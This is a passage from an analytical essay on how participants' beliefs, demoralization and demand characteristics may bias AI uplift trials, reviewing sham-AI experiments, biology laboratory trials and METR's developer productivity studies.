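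Negative information about the AI did little to lower expectations. In the letter experiment, people who read that the system harmed performance still expected to do better with it, and the researchers found no clear difference between them and those who read the positive description. Kloft and colleagues then ran an online study in which 95 people read the negative description and gave their expectations without doing the task, and analyzed data from 90 of them. One participant wrote of AI models, "I have no doubt that this one will do the same."

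Some of this optimism came from careless reading. Participants who were not tested on their understanding of the description expected to get about 20 more letters correct out of 200 with the AI. Those who had to pass a comprehension check expected about three more, which was not distinguishable from zero, but they still thought the AI would make them faster and improve their performance overall. A sentence in a consent form saying that the AI may not help is therefore unlikely to make participants' expectations neutral, particularly if they skim it.

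### Did anyone perform better?

The puzzle and mouse experiments found no clear change in measured performance. In the second puzzle experiment, the data were 7.7 times as likely if the sham had no effect as if it had one. This is moderately strong evidence against a large effect, but the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 5 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The earlier examples of bias in an uplift trial used reactions of 5 points, and the experiment could have missed an effect of that size. The mouse study is also small, and its designers chose a sample large enough to detect medium-sized effects.

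Kosch and colleagues nevertheless saw partial support for a performance effect because people who expected more from the webcam AI also tended to gain more with it (a correlation of 0.28). But if higher expectations improved performance, average performance should have risen along with average expectations, and it barely changed. The correlation could also have arisen without such an effect, because participants stated their expectations before each set of puzzles, so half of them had already finished a set without the AI when they predicted how they would do with it. Someone who noticed that she was improving could correctly predict a better second score for reasons unrelated to the AI. Von Felten and colleagues looked for a similar link between expectation and throughput and did not find one.

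Participants did better with the sham AI on only in the letter experiment, where they were 7 milliseconds faster and got about 1.4 more letters right per 200. Practice had a larger effect on speed, making them 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The headline of Aalto University's press release, *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, doesn't convey how small the gain was. In the release, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes that many studies "may have been skewed in favor of AI systems". That is a reasonable worry about user ratings, but a gain of about 1% in speed would hardly affect most comparisons of performance.

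Even this small gain is uncertain. The reported effect on speed is 0.12 standard deviations of the participants' individual differences between conditions. For the 58 people analyzed, a simple comparison of each person's two averages would give a t-statistic of about 0.9, far from statistical significance. The paper's own analysis looks more certain because it uses about 22,500 responses. It allows people to differ in overall speed but assumes that the sham affects everyone equally, so it probably understates how much the result could change with new participants.

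It is also odd that the gain did not depend on whether people believed the story, since the skeptics should have gained less if belief caused the gain. After learning the truth, 10 of the 64 said they had not believed in the AI, and 27 said they had partly believed in it. Perhaps some of them only claimed to have seen through the deception, as people do once they know the answer.

### The drift-diffusion analysis

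Kloft and colleagues used the *drift-diffusion model* to examine why people had become both faster and more accurate. The model treats a quick choice as a buildup of noisy evidence that ends when the person has enough to answer. It has three main parameters:

- The *drift rate*, ν, is how quickly useful evidence builds up.
- The *boundary separation*, α, is how much evidence the person wants before answering. A cautious person has a larger α.
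- The *non-decision time*, τ, covers everything else, such as seeing the letter and moving a finger.

In the simplest version of the model, these parameters determine accuracy and speed as follows:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−αν))

average response time = τ + (α / 2ν) × (2 × accuracy − 1).

For example, if the drift rate ν is 2 and caution α is 1.1, accuracy is 90% and the decision itself takes about 220 milliseconds. Raising either parameter by 10% increases accuracy to about 92%, but raising α lengthens the decision to about 253 milliseconds, while raising ν shortens it to about 209. A person who rushes lowers α and becomes faster but less accurate.

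With the sham AI on, the drift rate rose, the boundary separation rose slightly and the non-decision time fell, especially among people who had read the negative description. On this model, performance improved because people took in information faster and were readier to respond, though they were also slightly more cautious. This pattern would be expected if people concentrated harder or felt more confident, and it is evidence against their having simply traded accuracy for speed. But the analysis uses the same responses as the simple comparison of speed and accuracy, so it offers an explanation of the gain, not independent evidence that the gain is real.

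The researchers also argue that demand characteristics cannot explain the result, because people improved even after reading that the AI would make them perform worse. This makes it unlikely that participants simply acted as the description suggested. But they could still have guessed, despite the information sheet, that people who build and test an AI system hope it will work.

### Risk-taking and reliance

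Belief in an AI could also change how people approach a task without making them better at it. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) fitted participants with an electrode cap and told them that an AI would use their brain activity to play inaudible sounds that sharpen thinking. Participants then played a card game in which each card they turned over could win a few points or lose many. The researchers had rigged the game, so they measured risk-taking by the number of cards people turned over.

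The 27 people in the analysis expected to score 480 points with the cap on and 347 with it off, and after playing both ways they still thought it had helped. On average, though, the sham had no clear effect on how many cards they turned over. Only those who expected larger gains took more risks when they thought the cap was working. The researchers did not assign these expectations at random, so something else may explain the link. For example, a person eager to go along with the experiment might state a high expectation and also play more boldly.

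Leffrang and Mueller (2023), cited by von Felten and colleagues, tested reliance more directly. They presented the same statistical model under different labels and found that calling it "AI" changed what people thought of it but not how much they followed its advice.

### Working chatbots with misleading descriptions

Researchers can also vary what participants believe about the AI while giving everyone a real chatbot. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people use one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate an image, write a job-application message and invent funny acronyms. The researchers described the model either accurately, as a stronger model, or as a weaker one.

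Before using the model, people who had heard an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, while those who had heard an understated one rated it at 4.8. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people really had, and the description made no detectable difference. This is the most relevant result for an uplift trial's AI arm, because the participants had real answers to accept or reject. But there were only nine people for each combination of real and described model, and a $10 bonus for the best submission in each task may have kept everyone's effort up. Everyone also knew they had an AI, so the experiment does not show how people react to going without one.

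On the acronyms, participants with inflated descriptions also sent more and shorter messages than those with understated descriptions, and their submissions were closer to the chatbot's own wording. They were using weaker models on average, because a model can be described as better than it is only if a stronger one exists. So although their behavior looks like over-reliance, some of their short, repeated prompts may have been a response to disappointing answers. The comparison of quality avoids this problem because Morabito and colleagues also compared people using equally capable models.

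*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) found a similar split between opinions and behavior. People chose between a chatbot with five stars for performance and a more energy-efficient one with three, but both were the same model. Among the 173 people who saw the energy labels, those who chose the three-star version were less satisfied and rated its quality lower. The two groups did not differ significantly in the number or length of their prompts, though the test had little power to detect a difference. Because people chose their own version, the groups may also have differed from the start. The study did not measure how well anyone performed.

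### From short tasks to long trials

Sham AI consistently raised participants' expectations but improved their measured performance little or not at all. A large expectancy effect is therefore unlikely on tasks like these, but most of them leave little room for persistence. Participants can study a letter only while it is on the screen, and the puzzles end after 45 seconds. The puzzle experiments took about 15 and 40 minutes, so they cannot show how belief affects persistence over weeks of laboratory work.

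The experiments also provide little evidence about control participants who feel deprived. In most of the experiments, each person worked both with and without the sham, so nobody missed out for long. Even in the first puzzle experiment, the control group lacked only a system that would have changed the difficulty of some word games. That gives less reason for rivalry or demoralization than spending eight weeks without a chatbot while others use one.

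A background sham also gives participants no advice to follow, so it cannot lead them to over-rely on it. The assumption that belief has the same effect with and without a real AI is therefore doubtful for chatbots, so researchers can't simply subtract a sham effect from an uplift estimate. The sham experiments don't show whether using a working chatbot for weeks would correct an inflated belief, or strengthen it if the user can't tell when the advice is wrong.

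## What biology uplift trials recorded about participants' reactions

The Active Site trial followed 153 novices for eight weeks, from June to August 2025, far longer than the sham AI experiments lasted. Its researchers collected workload ratings, attendance, numbers of attempts, chat logs and opinions of AI. They did not set out to measure demoralization or expectancy effects, but a strong reaction would probably have affected at least some of these records.

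### The Active Site trial

Participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. They had to work out how to complete five laboratory tasks without instruction, and could try each one as often as they liked. The control arm could use the internet. The AI arm could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

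Participants knew which arm they were in, and the four-hour AI course had shown the control group what they would be missing. Graders, analysts and nearly all staff were blinded, so the researchers' own expectations should not have influenced the results much.

Hong and colleagues expected the AI to help. They chose the trial's size by assuming that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of AI users would complete all three core tasks, and they tested only for an improvement. A participant who guessed that the study aimed to show that AI helps would therefore have been roughly right.

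The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI arm and 6.6% of the control arm. Only nine people succeeded, so the data are compatible with AI reducing the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of controls (one-sided p = 0.059). The table combines attempt counts from the paper with success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

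| Outcome | Success, control arm | Success, AI arm | Median attempts to succeed, control arm | Median attempts to succeed, AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | – | – |
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 8 | 5 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 4 | 3 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| Production of a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 2 | 2 |
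| RNA quantification (extension) | 7% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.7 to 2.6). Even modest reactions from participants could noticeably change a measured effect that small.

### Effort and frustration

Each day, participants used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding work feels, to rate every task they had worked on. The table shows average ratings for the 64 people in each arm who met the trial's attendance rule.

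| Rating | Control arm, week 1 | Control arm, week 8 | AI arm, week 1 | AI arm, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Frustration | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Mental demand | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Performance | 5.1 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 5.1 |

Over the summer, the controls' effort did not fall further than the AI arm's, and their frustration did not rise. Demoralization should have lowered their effort more and probably increased their frustration. In the last week, the controls reported slightly more effort than the AI users did. If all 64 people in each arm answered, the published standard deviations put the AI arm's effort between 1.1 points below the controls' and 0.3 points above it (95% confidence interval). The controls may therefore have worked harder than the AI users, by up to half a standard deviation, but they are unlikely to have worked much less hard.

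Slightly higher reported effort among controls would fit rivalry. A simpler explanation would be that most people have to work harder without help, since the standard effort question asks how hard they had to work to reach their level of performance.

Hong and colleagues describe the two arms' ratings of effort, frustration and performance as similar. This is reasonable for effort and frustration but not for performance, which the AI arm rated 0.7 points higher in both weeks, a larger difference than would easily arise by chance. The standard version of this question runs from "perfect" to "failure", so a higher score means feeling less successful. If Active Site used that version, AI users felt less successful than controls even though they did better on most tasks, perhaps because they had expected more. If the scale ran the other way, AI users felt more successful.

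A more serious weakness of the ratings is that participants rated only the tasks they had worked on. Someone who gave up on cloning and switched to cell culture would have stopped rating cloning, so her average might not have changed.

### Attendance

Participants met the attendance rule if they came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished every task early. Twelve of the 76 controls and 13 of the 77 AI users did not meet it. These rates are almost equal, but in a trial of this size the true dropout rates could still differ by about ten percentage points in either direction.

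Attendance is also a weak measure of morale when people earn an hourly wage. The completion bonus could have been for succeeding at the tasks or for staying until the end. If it was for staying, both the wage and the bonus paid discouraged participants to keep coming, regardless of how hard they tried.

### What participants believed about the AI

Between week 2 and week 8, controls became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while AI users became less convinced that it had. Hong and colleagues argue that this shift must reflect the AI's limitations and not the general difficulty of the tasks, because both arms rated their workload similarly.

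The similar workloads in both arms and the shifts in participants' beliefs do not establish that the AI was limited, because the same results would appear if the tasks were very hard for everyone. AI users would struggle even with the AI and think less of it, while controls would also struggle and could easily imagine that AI would have made the difference. The AI's limitations also cannot explain why the controls' opinion of it rose, since very few of them used it during the trial. The errors in the chat transcripts are much better evidence of those limitations.

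Controls increasingly believed that they were missing something useful, which is the closest the trial's records come to a sign of resentful demoralization. But this belief may have resulted from failure rather than caused it, since more than nine in ten controls did not complete the core tasks and could blame the lack of AI. The workload ratings show no sign that controls who felt this way tried less hard, though the researchers published only averages for each arm and did not compare individuals' beliefs with their effort.

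The AI users' opinion of AI fell, and both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Orne's "good subjects" would have told the researchers that the AI was helping, so these responses suggest that participants felt free to report disappointing experiences, although they don't show how hard participants worked. The comparison also slightly favors YouTube, because AI users had three companies' models to choose from and may have split their votes.

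The researchers did not measure participants' beliefs before random assignment. They gave their "baseline" survey in the fifth session, when participants had known their arm for several days. Controls rated the usefulness of AI at 4.0 out of 5, and AI users rated it at 3.8. On a questionnaire about general confidence in their own abilities, controls averaged 3.8 and AI users averaged 3.9. Assignment therefore seems to have had little immediate effect on either measure, but a questionnaire about general confidence may not detect discouragement about one laboratory.

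Because beliefs changed during the trial, the bias they caused probably changed too. Enthusiasm for the AI may have helped its users with micropipetting in the first week. They could not start RNA quantification until session 23, by which time many had seen the AI make mistakes and much of that enthusiasm may have faded. The controls' sense of disadvantage would have been greater by then.

### Starting tasks and trying again

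Hong and colleagues found that more AI users than controls started the tasks, and that the AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. They concluded that AI lowered the barriers to getting started. It may well have, but expectancy effects could produce the same pattern, because participants' beliefs about the AI can also affect whether they attempt a task.

The two explanations are hard to separate in molecular cloning, for example. AI users first requested materials sooner than controls did, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. Extra confidence could lead people to act sooner without being right more often. An AI that quickly gives plausible but wrong answers could have the same effect, and the models often suggested the wrong materials for this task.

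The evidence of partial progress is more open to this kind of bias than the evidence of final success, because optimism can be enough to make a participant start a task but not to produce a correct plasmid. This matters because the case for a modest benefit from AI depends heavily on the intermediate steps.

The numbers of attempts are more reassuring about the controls' persistence. Controls who succeeded at cell culture needed a median of four attempts, compared with three in the AI arm, so many of them kept going after repeated failures. The gap in micropipetting was larger, at eight attempts to five. But during the first ten days, participants had to reach a minimum standard in micropipetting before they could move on to other tasks, so they had little choice but to repeat it. The medians also cover only participants who succeeded, which leaves out everyone who gave up after one or two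 attempts.

Participants could also choose which tasks to work on at any time. A control participant might sensibly have neglected a task that seemed to require AI and concentrated on one that didn't, much as the Tanzanian farmers may have saved their best land for another crop. She would work just as hard overall, but the control arm would do worse on the neglected task.

### Use of AI in both arms

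In an exit survey, 65 of the 76 controls said they had never used AI during the study. Two said they had used it once, two said occasionally, and seven did not answer. Removing the four who admitted using AI did not change the trial's conclusions. Even if all seven who did not answer had also used it, the total would be 11 people, or 14% of the control arm.

A control participant determined to catch up could have used AI secretly, but she could also have read about cell culture at home, which the rules prohibited for both arms. The published survey question covers only AI, so it cannot reveal rivalry that took the form of reading at home.

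The controls ran more internet searches than the AI users did, but they had to search for things that the AI users could ask a chatbot. Comparing searches alone therefore understates the AI users' effort, and there is no obvious way to convert prompts into an equivalent number of searches.

AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models at all. The heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. If participants felt pressure to rely on the AI, many resisted it. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether heavy use helped or hurt.

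Low use may have had causes other than a reaction to the study. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, points out that such a trial measures the combined effect of the model's capability and people's ability to use it. Many participants may have been slow to learn what the models could do. METR also says that nobody yet knows whether these trials overestimate or underestimate the effects of AI outside the laboratory.

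### Two other biology trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a three-day task. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, reported by Zhang and colleagues, 57 participants did written and coding tasks on computers. Ten of them alternated between working with and without AI. The table compares the features of the three trials most relevant to participants' reactions.

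| Trial | What the AI arm was told about using AI | Pay | Records related to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | Free to use any of the models provided | Hourly, plus a completion bonus | Daily workload ratings, attendance, attempts, computer logs |
| Los Alamos | Encouraged to use the model's "deep research" mode | None reported | Observers' notes and results of each stage |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | Encouraged to use AI | $28 an hour for written tasks, $50 for coding | Time worked, plus an answer and a confidence rating every 30 minutes |

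### Observation and help at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos researchers kept participants apart, so the controls had little chance to compare themselves with the AI users. But staff watched every participant at work, partly for safety. An employee in either arm who is failing at an unfamiliar task in front of colleagues may worry more about looking foolish than about the hypothesis.

The staff also helped people who were stuck. On the first attempt, three of the five AI users and one of the five controls finished all three days. After brief guidance from an expert and a second attempt, the totals rose to four and three. With so few people, the gap could have narrowed by chance, but the help resembles what Shadish and colleagues call compensatory equalization. The researchers warn that, because they helped, their results do not establish how difficult the task is without AI.

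Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that payment could attract people who are mainly interested in the money, or create "a feeling of indebtedness" that alters the results. A participant who feels indebted has a reason to be a good subject, so the worry about indebtedness is a concern about demand characteristics, though they don't use that term.

Some of their advice for future trials would make participants' reactions harder to detect, or stronger. They recommend that observers record how people interact with the AI and avoid inferring what they think or feel. This makes the notes more objective, but readers can't tell from them whether a control participant is confused or has stopped caring, unless someone also asks her. They also suggest adding obstacles such as mislabeled samples or tight time limits, so that fewer people succeed without AI. Control participants who keep failing because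 of hidden obstacles seem especially likely to become discouraged. Because so few of them would succeed, losing even a few successes to discouragement would greatly change the ratio between the arms.

### Time and confidence in the computer-based study

Scale AI and SecureBio recorded persistence more directly. Every 30 minutes, participants gave their best answer and their confidence in it. They stopped when their time ran out or when they decided they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. A discouraged participant could therefore stop early, so stopping times can show whether one arm gave up sooner. But stopping early is ambiguous too, since a participant with AI may stop because she is satisfied with her answer.

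AI users were more confident than controls at every checkpoint. Their scores improved over time on most of the tests, while the controls' scores hardly changed. The controls may have run out of ideas or stopped trying, and either would produce flat scores. The controls also rated the tasks as much more difficult, as one would expect of people without a useful tool, whatever their morale.

The findings on frustration are hard to reconcile. An AI model blinded to arm coded participants' written responses, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that frustration was 39 percentage points more common in responses written with AI. But their simple counts show that only 31% of participants with AI, and 22% of those without it, ever expressed frustration. The researchers do not intend the counts as a comparison of the arms, but a 39-point difference between responses would still be possible only if a frustrated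 minority had a large influence on the estimate.

The study's own questions may also have encouraged participants to express frustration with the AI or with not having it. After each task, the researchers suggested topics for a written reflection. They invited AI users to describe times when the AI had been "unhelpful, misleading, or frustrating", and asked controls which of the day's roadblocks an AI might have helped them overcome. The ten people who alternated between conditions saw both sets of questions repeatedly over two months.

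These ten participants did not go without AI for long, so they had little reason for lasting resentment. But someone who used AI on one task may find the next one more tedious without it, and put in less effort than someone who never had it. Alternating conditions does not control for this effect. Some participants also had experience evaluating AI models, which would have made the study's purpose easy to guess.

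Participants' reactions are nevertheless unlikely to explain most of the uplift in this study. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, controls scored 10%, AI users scored 41%, and the models working alone also averaged 41%. A participant could have matched the AI arm's average by copying the model's answers, without any extra motivation. Demoralization could explain the whole gap only if it had cut the controls' scores by about three quarters, from 41% to 10%.

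On the longest task, people without AI scored slightly higher than AI users (58% to 53%), even though the task took up to 13 hours and gave them plenty of time to become discouraged. All participants had received the most important research paper for the task, so AI had less to add. If simply knowing their arm strongly affected performance, AI users should have scored higher here too. But only 15 people did this task, so the comparison is weak.

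### Trials by companies and governments

Published accounts of company trials rarely contain enough detail for this kind of analysis. Paskov and colleagues note that studies often omit important methods for safety reasons, and give Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 as an example. One of the experts they interviewed said of the reports that accompany new models, "It's often very difficult to know what was actually done". The expert could not always tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or planned a project.

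A trial's length and task affect which reactions are likely. Participants have little time to become discouraged during an afternoon's multiple-choice test, while the results of a week of planning depend heavily on how long they are willing to keep improving their work. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with PhD-level training averaged 0.64 on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario when they had AI, and 0.37 with only the internet. Experts in the internet-only group might have resented losing a tool they use every day and handed in weaker plans, but average scores can't show whether they did.

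OpenAI and RAND published the best-known earlier trials in 2024. Both studied planning with models that are now obsolete, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. OpenAI gave its AI arm a research version of its model with fewer restrictions, while participants in RAND's AI arm encountered refusals, which could have reduced both the help they received and their enthusiasm for the tool.

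### How practitioners describe expectancy effects

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed regarded expectancy as a real problem for uplift studies. In the May 2026 version of their paper, the researchers list it among nine challenges and classify it as a problem earlier trials also faced but standard remedies do not adequately solve for AI. Because researchers can seldom blind participants to chatbot use, practitioners mentioned blinding graders and analysts as a partial substitute.

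According to Paskov and colleagues, participants' expectations cause different problems depending on how people use the result. If a developer wants to know what its model can do, the effects of users' beliefs make the estimate misleading. If a government compares two trials, participants may have had different expectations because the researchers described the AI differently or recruited different people, so the uplift estimates could differ even if the models were equally helpful.

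The paper does not estimate the size of expectancy effects. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, while the Active Site trial was still running, so the practitioners could not draw on its results.

In describing the nine solutions that practitioners proposed, Paskov and colleagues explicitly link only one, analysis after the trial, to expectancy. Their examples include adjusting for people who broke the rules, reweighting the data to account for dropouts, and examining the detailed logs that uplift studies produce. These methods can address some consequences of participants' reactions, such as secret AI use or uneven dropout, but they can't recover beliefs that nobody measured. For example, a log of a participant's searches doesn't show how many more she would have made if she had thought she could succeed.

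## What software trials recorded about participants' reactions

Most participants in the biology trials spent the whole study either with AI or without it. In its trials of programmers, the nonprofit METR randomly assigned tasks, rather than people, to the two conditions, so every developer worked under both and could react to both.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI,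 running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers earned $150 an hour, usually recorded their screens, and reported how long each task took.

Like the participants who alternated between conditions in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, these developers had little reason for lasting resentment. But they could still try harder on one kind of task than on the other, and one task could affect the next. The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2025) objects that developers chose the order of their tasks, so fatigue or practice with a new tool could have affected the times. For example, if developers saved the tasks without AI for their most energetic hours, working with AI would look slower than it is. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this but could not rule it out.

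### The gap between belief and measurement

Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. They forecast before the study that AI would cut their time by 24%, and estimated afterward that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The models are long out of date, so as a measure of AI the result is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still one of the best records of how participants' beliefs relate to their performance.

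The slowdown is only just distinguishable from zero. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reproduced the 19% estimate from METR's public data, but got an interval from −0.2% to 41.6% with a method better suited to a sample of 16 developers.

Developers had several cues that METR was interested in AI making people faster. METR welcomed them to the "METR Human Uplift Pilot" in their instructions and explained in the recruitment text that it wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research. A developer who wanted to confirm this apparent hypothesis could easily have reported shorter times for the tasks with AI. The reported times showed a slowdown instead. On tasks with both reported times and screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by developers' reports and 25% by the length of the recordings.

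This is good evidence that developers did not try hard to please the experimenters by making AI look fast. It doesn't rule out a weaker effort, which could have reduced the slowdown.

The estimate of a 20% saving was easier to bias because developers gave it in a survey and it had no effect on the recorded times. Some may have exaggerated out of politeness. But the developers had forecast a similar saving before doing the work, and outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted even larger ones (39% and 38%). The simplest explanation is that the developers believed their estimates. They may even have been right about many individual tasks. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, and Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

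If developers' optimism about AI shortened the tasks they did with it, the effect was too small to prevent the slowdown. Becker and colleagues think optimism probably made the slowdown worse, because developers were free to stop using AI when it didn't help but often kept using it. Developers are presumably optimistic outside trials too, so an estimate of AI's everyday effect should include this kind of overuse, but not overuse that happens only because of the study.

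### Checks for overuse and extra effort

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not settle the other ten. One of the unsettled explanations is that the experiment caused developers to overuse AI. Several developers said that taking part had sometimes led them to use AI unproductively.

The researchers also asked developers whether they had used AI as they normally would, experimented with it, or used it as much as possible. In the main discussion they report no clear difference in slowdown between these groups, but in a figure caption they write that developers who experimented or used AI as much as possible slowed down more. With only 16 developers, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the study may have made AI look worse by encouraging people to overuse it.

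The study gave developers some encouragement by training them to use Cursor and occasionally emailing them tips on using it better. The instructions also included sample notes for developers to imitate. In one, Cursor had written most of the code from a simple prompt, and in another it had caused a problem that took 30 minutes to fix. A third began, "Not being able to use AI was tough", so developers read how a task without AI might feel before they had done one.

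Becker and colleagues did not directly test whether developers worked harder without AI. They came closest in the exit interviews, where they could ask about effort, focus and the effects of being recorded. Reports about effort were mixed. One developer said using AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. In the recordings, developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time when AI was allowed. They may have concentrated harder without it, or they may just have had less to do while the AI worked.

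It is possible to calculate how much extra effort would be needed to change the conclusion. The trial compares times as a ratio, so the earlier model of bias becomes

reported ratio = true ratio × reaction with AI ÷ reaction without AI.

Each reaction is the factor by which knowing the condition changes the time a task takes. The reported ratio of time with AI to time without it was 1.19. If AI made no difference and developers reacted only on the tasks without it, they would have had to work 19% faster on those tasks, finishing them in 84% of their usual time (1 ÷ 1.19). This is conceivable, since unpaid participants in the experiment by de Quidt and colleagues pressed keys about 19% faster when researchers asked them to work harder as a favor. However, programming leaves less room for improvement through effort alone.

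If AI had really cut time by 20%, as the developers believed, they would have had to finish the tasks without AI in 67% of their usual time (0.8 ÷ 1.19) to produce the measured 19% slowdown. That means working almost 50% faster than normal. Extra effort on the tasks without AI might explain the slowdown, but it is unlikely to have hidden a benefit as large as the one developers reported.

### Being recorded, and pleasing METR

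Some of the developers later wrote publicly about the trial. One, who maintains a large JavaScript project, said that being recorded kept them from getting distracted on both kinds of task, because someone might be watching. Another said they normally drifted off to social media while an AI worked and stayed there long after it had finished, but did this much less during the trial.

If programmers are usually more distracted when they use AI, being watched would have shortened the tasks with AI more than those without it. The trial would then have underestimated how much AI slowed these developers in everyday work. But being recorded did not keep everyone focused. Becker and colleagues quote a developer who spent the waiting time on Twitter.

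One developer, whose pay went to an employer, denied working slowly to earn more. The developer also denied trying to please METR, which did not seem to want any particular result. Such denials are weak evidence because few people would admit to biasing a study, a problem Orne saw in interviews. Developers who comment publicly may also differ from the other participants. Still, a developer who doesn't think the researchers prefer one result has no reason to favor either condition for their sake.

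### Refusal to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents, AI tools that can carry out whole tasks. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February but warned that they were an unreliable guide to AI's effect. In the table, a negative number means developers were faster when they could use AI.

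| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR's main concern was that more developers were declining to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. One developer from the first trial wanted to help with the research but was torn, saying, "I really like using AI!" METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed to the refusals.

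In surveys, 30% to 50% of participating developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another compared working "the old fashioned way" to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

Some participants in the first trial had already seemed reluctant to work without AI. One said afterwards that they would probably not join another such study, to avoid doing half their work without AI. Another later described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without it.

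Earlier evidence suggested that experts might compete with the AI, as teachers supposedly did in the John Henry effect, or resent having to work without it. The developers' comments in the second trial sound much more like resentment. But their reluctance to work without AI mostly affected which people and tasks entered the trial, which is different from demoralization during it.

### Selection before assignment and discouragement after it

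Developers withheld some tasks before the coin flip, which limits the result to the remaining tasks but does not make the comparison of those tasks unfair. They mostly withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot, so the trial probably underestimates AI's benefit across all their work.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI cuts the time by 4% on 90 of them and by 80% on the other ten, for an overall saving of 11.6%. If she withholds those ten from the trial, it will measure a saving of only 4%, even if she works just as hard on the remaining tasks.

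Both trials suggest that developers can partly predict where AI will help. In the first, AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast a saving of at least a third. For the second, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had forecast a large benefit, compared with 6% overall. The withheld tasks may have offered larger savings, but nobody timed them.

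Developers' behavior after random assignment is a separate problem because it can make the comparison between the remaining tasks unfair. The table shows how several possible reactions to a task without AI would affect the result.

| Reaction to a task without AI | Recorded time without AI | Estimated speedup from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons the task, if it is longer than average | Shorter on average | Too low |
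| Finishes it with fewer tests or less documentation | Shorter | Too low |
| Works unusually hard to show that AI is unnecessary | Shorter | Too low |
| Becomes discouraged and finishes slowly | Longer | Too high |

In the second trial, some developers were less likely to complete tasks when they couldn't use AI. One completed none of those tasks, so the trial can't show how much AI sped up that developer. Some also said the quality of their work differed between conditions. In the first trial, by contrast, developers failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it. They deliberately dropped another 24 for reasons they said were unrelated to AI. Among developers with no failed tasks, the slowdown was 21%.

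METR thinks its later estimates are probably a lower bound on AI's benefit. Selection and abandoned tasks support this view, but discouragement could also slow developers who finish their tasks, which would make the estimates too high. METR does not list this problem. Someone who dreads a task enough to withhold it might well work slowly on a similar one, so the estimates are a lower bound only if this effect is small.

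Using AI on one task may also make people less persistent on the next. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who had asked AI for direct answers skipped 13% of problems when they later had to work alone, compared with 7% for people who had not used AI. The first group also did worse than it had on an earlier test. People chose how to use the AI, so differences in motivation may explain part of the gap. If developers react similarly, a trial that has them alternate between working with and without AI would overestimate AI's benefit.

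In the second trial, developers who used agents also often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR therefore began redesigning the study. It considered running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and giving everyone a fixed set of tasks. It also considered randomizing developers instead of tasks, though it expected this to make recruitment harder.

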